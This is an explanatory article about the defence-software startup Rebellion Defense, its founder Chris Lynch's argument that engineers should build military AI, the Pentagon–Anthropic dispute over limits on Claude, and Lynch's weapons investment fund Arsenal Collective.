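Rebellion's hiring drew as much attention as its products. Robert Daigle, the Pentagon's head of cost assessment during JEDI, became Rebellion's chief operations officer. Jane Lee, who had advised the Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell on government spending, handled the company's relations with Congress. Nick Sinai, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, joined the board. Ben FitzGerald held a senior post in the Pentagon's acquisition office until 2019 and invested in Rebellion the same year.

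Two Rebellion engineers joined President Biden's transition team in the autumn of 2020. David Recordon, an adviser to the company, became the White House's director of technology, then returned to Rebellion in September 2022 as chief technology officer. Schmidt had led influential government advisory bodies on national security.

Such moves are a reasonable cause for concern. An official who hopes for a job at a company may favour it, which was the fear about Deap Ubhi and Amazon during JEDI, and an investor who advises the government to buy more AI may profit from the advice. But neither Vox nor the summaries of the Forbes article describes an official steering a contract to Rebellion, and a company that had corrupted the purchasing system would presumably have won more than a few million dollars. The connections seem to have helped more with raising money, because investors could take the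 presence of so many former officials as a sign that orders would follow. Rebellion spent $430,000 on lobbying about AI in 2022 and 2023.

### Complaints from former staff

Vox spoke to seven anonymous former employees, who described a toxic and disorganised workplace. One said that people who challenged the prevailing view got fired, despite the company's talk of "radical transparency". Several said managers ignored women's opinions in meetings. Rebellion replied that 70% of its employees had said in an anonymous survey that they felt free to speak their minds, and that 80% of its product leaders came from under-represented groups. The survey result is compatible with both accounts, since the other 30% did not say they felt free to speak.

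Former employees also alleged that colleagues had put classified material into ordinary Slack channels and Google documents. The company denied this and said it strictly followed government rules. The allegation resembles the one about the DDS waivers, but it is based on anonymous testimony, whereas the auditors in the DDS case had signed documents as evidence.

Vox used LinkedIn data to put the median employee's time at the company at about a year. This is weaker evidence of unhappiness than it seems, because a company that grows from 160 people to 300 in little more than a year will have many new employees even if nobody leaves.

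Staff had a more substantial complaint about customers, since employees who had joined to defend democracy could reasonably want to know which governments Rebellion would sell to. One former employee said that people had asked managers to rule out sales to police forces or Saudi Arabia, and that the managers would not take a firm position. Lynch had told Nextgov in 2021 that employees met monthly to discuss the kinds of projects they would refuse. When Vox asked about limits on the use of its products, Rebellion sent a page of ethical principles from its website.

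### The missing contract and Lynch's exit

By early 2023 Rebellion was counting on a Defense Department contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a "tactical threat awareness" tool it had built, which was supposed to use AI to help with battlefield decisions. Leaders had told staff that the contract was nearly certain. In March, according to *Military AI Startup Rebellion Defense*, Lynch told a meeting at the Washington headquarters that the company would not be getting it. Rebellion then laid off about 90 people, many of them recent hires. The company's news index, *All Articles*, lists a 27 April post called "A Difficult Decision for Rebellion", which probably announced the layoffs.

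A spokesperson, Gia DeHart, told Forbes that the Pentagon had still not awarded the contract to anyone, and called this an example of the difficulties startups face there. If so, Rebellion had lost out because of delay, not because a competitor had a better product. The complaint is fair, but the founders had accepted this risk in 2019.

Rebellion had let go most of its UK staff by the end of 2022. On 20 March 2023, Rebellion Defense's *Rebellion to Support UK Ministry of Defence* (2023) announced a contract for Iris Extract, with praise from the ministry's chief information officer. The UK operation had shut by September that year.

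Forbes's sources blamed Lynch's forecasts as well as the missing contract. They said he had predicted between $50 million and nearly $100 million in total contract value for 2023, against the $20 million or so the company achieved, and that he left at the board's request. A contract worth tens of millions could explain most of the shortfall from his lower figure, but hardly the shortfall from the higher one. It was unwise to treat an unsigned Pentagon contract as certain, and Lynch, who had watched JEDI stall in the courts, had more reason than most founders to know it. Whether he misled anyone depends on what he told the board about the odds, which is not public.

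Accounts of his departure give different months because he left in two stages. He was still chief executive on 20 March 2023, when the company announced the British contract. Barry Sowerwine, a longtime adviser, took over in May as interim chief executive, and the company published an interview with the two men on 30 May. Lynch stayed on as interim chief strategy officer and adviser until 20 September. He told Defense One that he was ready for new endeavours, remained one of Rebellion's largest shareholders, and was excited about what its new leaders would do. He did not mention forecasts or the board in the remarks Defense One printed.

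### Rebellion after Lynch

FitzGerald, who had become executive chair in May 2023, took over as chief executive on 1 January 2024. An anonymous investor told Forbes that the smaller company had enough money for several years. It had also found customers for Nova: the Army, the National Nuclear Security Administration (which looks after American nuclear weapons) and SOFWERX, a technology incubator for special operations forces. Demarest (2023), in *Ben FitzGerald named CEO at software specialist Rebellion Defense*, noted that Rebellion did not disclose the value of any of these deals. FitzGerald thought that startups became secure only when they had production contracts with the main armed services, and that research money was for things the services might or might not buy later.

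In February 2024 Rebellion Defense said it would write custom software for Project Overmatch, the Navy's effort to connect its ships, aircraft and sensors, as a subcontractor to the design firm Fuse. This departed from the founders' plan and was close to the ordinary contracting Lynch had wanted to avoid, but the customer paid for the engineers. Iris did better too. The Navy hired Rebellion in March 2024 to improve its target recognition and expanded the contract in April 2025. Iris had taken about five years to get that far, and Lynch had left more than a year earlier.

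The company's old website has no news after that month and is now at an archive address. The current site belongs to Rebellion Industries, whose founder and chief executive is Shu Chowdhury. Rebellion now offers to protect data centres, power grids and other infrastructure from drones, using a small radar called ARGUS and software that interprets what it detects. Remote First Jobs' job listing *Rebellion Industries* gives the founding year as 2025 and the staff as 11 to 50. In November 2026 the South Korean arms maker Hanwha Systems announced a pilot contract to supply the company with short-range radars (Fox and Lion's *Hanwha Systems to export short-range AESA radar to U.S. firm Rebellion Industries*, 2026). The radars will go first to civilian sites such as refineries and stadiums.

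Lynch's company sold only software, and only to governments, so the new business has little in common with it except the name and Iris, which is now the operator's console. The new business calls itself "an old name given new meaning" and describes its team as newly formed. It isn't clear whether Chowdhury's business took over the old company or just bought the name and the software, or what Lynch and the 2021 investors got for their shares.

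## The argument for building military AI, and the Arsenal fund

Lynch used much the same argument to recruit for DDS and then for Rebellion, that people who understand technology have a duty to help the military use it. He made this argument to students as well as reporters. FedScoop's *Chris Lynch*, an author biography from his Rebellion years, describes him as a Stanford computer science lecturer who "encourages nerds to serve in government". In *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War*, Blank (2020) recounts a Stanford class on military AI where Lynch explained how he had built DDS.

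### The case for taking part

Lynch made the argument most fully to VentureBeat in early 2019, while he still ran DDS. He said that governments will use AI in war whatever American engineers do, so engineers who refuse to help are only refusing to help the United States, and perhaps leaving it with "far worse tools". If technologists stay away, he argued, people who know nothing about AI will decide how the military uses it. He told Mehta that those people would turn to other non-technical people, who would make terrible products. He concluded that engineers are obliged to take part, and said that DDS gave them a say because it dealt routinely with senior generals and answered to the defense secretary.

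People without technical knowledge do make bad technical decisions, as the argument's middle step holds, and the medical records that doctors scanned into an unreadable format are a fair example. But knowing how to build a targeting system well gives an engineer no special authority on whether anyone should build it.

Lynch also told Mehta that the Pentagon had a place for people who did not want to work on weapons. There was plenty of other work. For example, DDS was replacing a program, used by soldiers entering boot camp, that dated from the end of the 1980s and did not support a mouse. Being able to choose such work makes the duty easier to accept, but an engineer who spends two years on boot-camp software has little say over weapons, where Lynch thought technical judgement mattered so much.

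Lynch had earlier presented the ethics of military AI to VentureBeat as a discussion that engineers should join. By September 2019, when he was hiring for Rebellion, he treated the first question in that discussion, whether to work with defence at all, as a distraction. He told Defense One that he wanted engineers to be proud of their work and not "get caught up in the drama" over that question.

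### Talent, allies and safety

Lynch and Lewis (2021), in *On the Digital Brink*, turned the argument into proposals. They thought that the United States had the best software in the world but that its military adopted it too slowly. The main processor in the F-35 fighter performs 400 billion operations a second, they noted, while an Nvidia computer for self-driving cars performs 320 trillion, or 800 times as many. (The two figures probably count different kinds of arithmetic, so the real gap may be smaller.)

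They wanted the Pentagon to bring in more technologists on terms like DDS's tours of duty, and to attract them with work that matters, since it can't match their pay. They also wanted it to move faster, because a standard 24-month purchasing plan may be out of date before anyone carries it out. They used DDS projects as examples. In Afghanistan, the team took 15 weeks to reprogram a system that NATO advisers used to stay in touch with their Afghan counterparts, when the planned update would have taken up to two years. Its drone jammers for Iraq cost $100,000 in total, after contractors had spent tens of millions on the same threat without success.

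Lynch and Lewis argued that allied democracies can fight together only if their systems are compatible and can resist hacking. They wrote that British officials had feared their Ministry of Defence would fall too far behind to communicate smoothly with the Americans, and had moved to set up their own Defence Digital Service. They did not discuss the main obstacles to sharing, such as secrecy and export controls. Rebellion was selling to both governments and stood to gain from closer cooperation, but the point about compatibility is sound.

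The essay is also the closest Lynch has come to discussing the safety of military AI. It concedes that self-driving cars have killed pedestrians their software failed to identify, and that some algorithms repeat their programmers' biases, but argues that people are worse at processing data, since a tired analyst looking through thousands of photographs is more likely to miss the target. That may be true on average, but a fault in widely used software can affect every unit that relies on it, while an analyst's lapse affects one set of photographs. VentureBeat reported that DDS's AI work in 2019 left final decisions to humans. Lynch does not appear to have commented publicly on whether that should remain the rule, or on catastrophic risks from AI.

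### Project Maven and the effect of refusing

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Project Maven. They argued that Google should not be in the business of war and could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to its customers. Google left the project and adopted a policy against building autonomous weapons.

Lynch's reply is about consequences, so it addresses only part of this objection. Someone who thinks it wrong to help choose targets can agree that another company will do the work and still refuse. His argument applies better to those who refused because they hoped to stop or slow the technology.

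He has good evidence against them. Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment that a colonel on the Maven team had wanted Google to make "a kind of Google Earth for war", in which a user would click on a white dot on a digital map, take its coordinates and target it. Palantir, a data analysis company, now supplies the Maven system, which the Pentagon uses for battlefield awareness and target recognition. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, the military has deployed it throughout the department and made it a programme of record, which gives it long-term funding. Google has also returned to military work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google and three other companies AI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

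The protest changed who built Maven and, for some years, what Google was willing to do. It may have delayed the system, but it did not stop the Pentagon from getting it. A refusal by several leading companies at once might have done more, but the head of Clarifai, another Maven contractor, was saying that AI companies had a responsibility to take part.

Lynch's own argument also implies that refusal has some effect. If engineers who stay away leave the United States with far worse tools, they have changed what gets built. An opponent of American military power might welcome that, but someone worried about civilian deaths probably should not, because poor target recognition can kill the wrong people. Lynch's case is most persuasive to people with this second concern.

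### The Anthropic dispute

A harder question for Lynch is whether the people who build military AI can limit its use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had been supplying them to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used its models.

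In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree.

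Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, called the designation unprecedented for an American company.

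The government argued that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier of critical AI makes operations uncertain if it keeps control over lawful uses. Commanders have reason to want software they can count on. The California court agreed that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but ruled on 27 August that it had gone much further by unlawfully punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

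The government won a separate case over a designation under a different law. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to the request because it had reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018. Lynch does not appear to have commented on the dispute.

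Taking part gave Anthropic some influence, because the Pentagon worked under its two limits for more than a year. But the company could not keep those limits once the Pentagon objected. Reports differ on what its competitors obtained. According to Duffy's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, OpenAI soon announced a Pentagon deal that it said contained all the safety terms Anthropic had wanted and more. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI and xAI had given in to the Pentagon's demands. If OpenAI's account is right, a supplier can still negotiate limits.

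The dispute exposes a tension between the two halves of Lynch's argument. Refusing Pentagon work achieves little when other companies are ready to step in, as Palantir did with Maven. But the more easily the Pentagon can replace a supplier, the less power a company that stays has to insist on conditions.

Lynch might reply that in early 2019 he was talking about engineers inside the government. They can influence how thoroughly the military tests a weapon or what its operator sees without relying on contract terms. DDS staff could also take a disagreement to the defense secretary, but the secretary still decides. Pentagon policy also gives the secretary considerable discretion. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this does not require a person to approve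 each target, so a commander can assess the situation and launch a weapon that then selects targets by itself.

### Arsenal Collective

Lynch runs Arsenal Collective, the weapons fund, with Joshua Baer, the founder of the startup investor Capital Factory. Nearly everything public about the fund comes from the two partners' own organisations. Arsenal says on its website that it invests from the "pre-seed" stage, when a company may not yet have a product, through Series A, usually the first large round of venture funding. Capital Factory said in *Reloading the Arsenal*, its listing for Lynch's speech on 27 August 2026, that he would end by announcing the "newly launched Arsenal Fund". Neither the website nor the listing gives the fund's size or names its investors.

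Arsenal calls itself the first venture fund "purpose-built" for weaponry and related hardware. This claim is hard to check and depends on a narrow definition. *Y Combinator’s first bet on weapons eyes a U.S.-China war* (Ma, 2024) reported that the startup incubator backed a weapons company in 2024, and specialist defence investors existed well before that. But *Missile Interceptor Startup Furientis Attracts Blue-Chip Investors* (Schwartz and Hornstein) notes that some venture firms could not buy into weapons makers because their investors forbade it. A fund that announces its purpose at the start avoids that problem.

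The fund's fields include autonomous craft for space, air, land and sea, guided munitions, and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. It also lists anti-satellite weapons, directed-energy weapons that disable targets with beams, offensive cyber hardware, and the factories and minerals needed to make all this. It names five companies:

| Company | What it makes, according to Arsenal |
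|---|---|
| Saronic | Autonomous ships; holds a $392 million Navy contract |
| Fortastra | Manoeuvrable spacecraft to escort, inspect and pursue others; first launch due in 2026 |
| Union | A network of factories that can switch to military production when demand rises |
| North Vector Dynamics | Low-cost drone interceptors and loitering munitions |
| XP Aerospace | A medium-range air-to-air missile at a third of the usual cost |

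Arsenal does not give the date, size or price of any of these investments. Saronic is an odd fit for an early-stage fund launched in 2026, because it was already raising very large sums by then. Arsenal may be listing a stake that one of the partners acquired earlier. The technical claims are also Arsenal's own, such as that XP's missile is half the size of existing ones and that an aircraft could carry four times as many. Halving the size would ordinarily double the number, so the claim must depend on how XP measures size or mounts the missiles.

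North Vector intends its interceptor to be free of ITAR, the US arms export rules, so that NATO countries can make and share it more easily. This is in some tension with the promise of "the reindustrialization of America" on the company's website, but it is consistent with the 2021 essay's case for equipping allies.

### From software to munitions

Arsenal's case for weapons repeats much of Lynch's case for software: America's rivals are moving faster than the Pentagon, large contractors are slow and expensive, and new companies can do better. But in 2021 Lynch thought the military was short of good software and people to write it, and urged it to become "the greatest software enterprise that there is". Arsenal says the military is short of munitions and factories, because modern wars use up weapons faster than American industry can replace them. Lynch's biographies have changed accordingly.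 FedScoop's mentions JEDI and Hack the Pentagon first, while Capital Factory's *Chris Lynch* lists counter-drone and biometric hardware first among his achievements at DDS.

The economics are different too, because a missile company has to pay for every missile it makes. Arsenal's early investments can cover a design and some prototypes, but later investors will probably have to pay for the factory. Such investors are plentiful at the moment. Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) put investment in defence technology at $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026, compared with the previous record of $9.6 billion for all of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint in Capital Factory's listing that weapons are "underfunded", although much of the money went to large companies such as Anduril, and the youngest companies may still struggle to raise enough.

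Selling may be somewhat easier than it was for Rebellion, because the armed services already have budgets for missiles and use them up. Lynch seems to have learned from that company's poor sales. Beaten Zone Venture Partners' *Chris Lynch (Managing Partner, Arsenal)*, a podcast interview, advertises his advice on finding the officials who control programmes and budgets, and on when to work with prime contractors. It is also billed as covering how Arsenal evaluates the founders of "dual-use" companies, which Rebellion had chosen not to be.

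In 2019, Lynch addressed his argument to engineers and offered them a say in how the military would use AI. Arsenal is looking for founders, and on its website it offers them money and help to produce weapons quickly. The site describes autonomous platforms that "operate independently at the edge", meaning close to the fighting and away from central control, and does not mention human control over them.
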